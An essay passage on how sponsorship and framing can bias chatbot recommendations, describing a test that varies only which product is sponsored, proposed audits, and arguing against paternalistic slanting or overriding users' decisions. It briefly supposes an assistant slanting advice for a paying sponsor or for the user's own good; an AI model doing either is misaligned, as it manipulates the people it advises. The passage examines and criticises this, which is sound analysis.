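It would be more practical to judge influence by what it depends on. A chatbot's praise for a novel gives a reader useful information if it depends on her having said she likes sea stories, but not if the chatbot would praise any book whose publisher paid. Testers can tell the difference by sending the model the same request several times and changing only which book is sponsored. If the descriptions change with the sponsorship, the sponsor is influencing the advice. No one can run this test on a surgeon, whose wording may depend on what he wants without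 his noticing.

The test requires access to the model's instructions, which companies may not want to give. Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of those instructions, and for separating the part of a system that recommends products from the company's commercial aims. Neither measure would catch every bias. A quirk in training might make a model favour surgery over tablets in every conversation, with no sponsor for testers to change. Testers could detect a habit of listing surgery first by reversing the order, but they might not think to look for an option that the model never mentions.

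An assistant might also slant its descriptions for the user's own good, for instance by dwelling on the risks of an investment that looks unsuitable for her. It seems better for the assistant, like a surgeon, to state its recommendation openly, since she may have a good reason to choose the investment anyway, such as being able to afford the loss.

Framing effects are not a reason for an assistant to obey users less. If an assistant ignored a user's decision because its own wording might have caused that decision, the user would lose even the formal authority she has now. The assistant could instead describe the options again in different words, ask whether she still wants the same one, and then do as she says.
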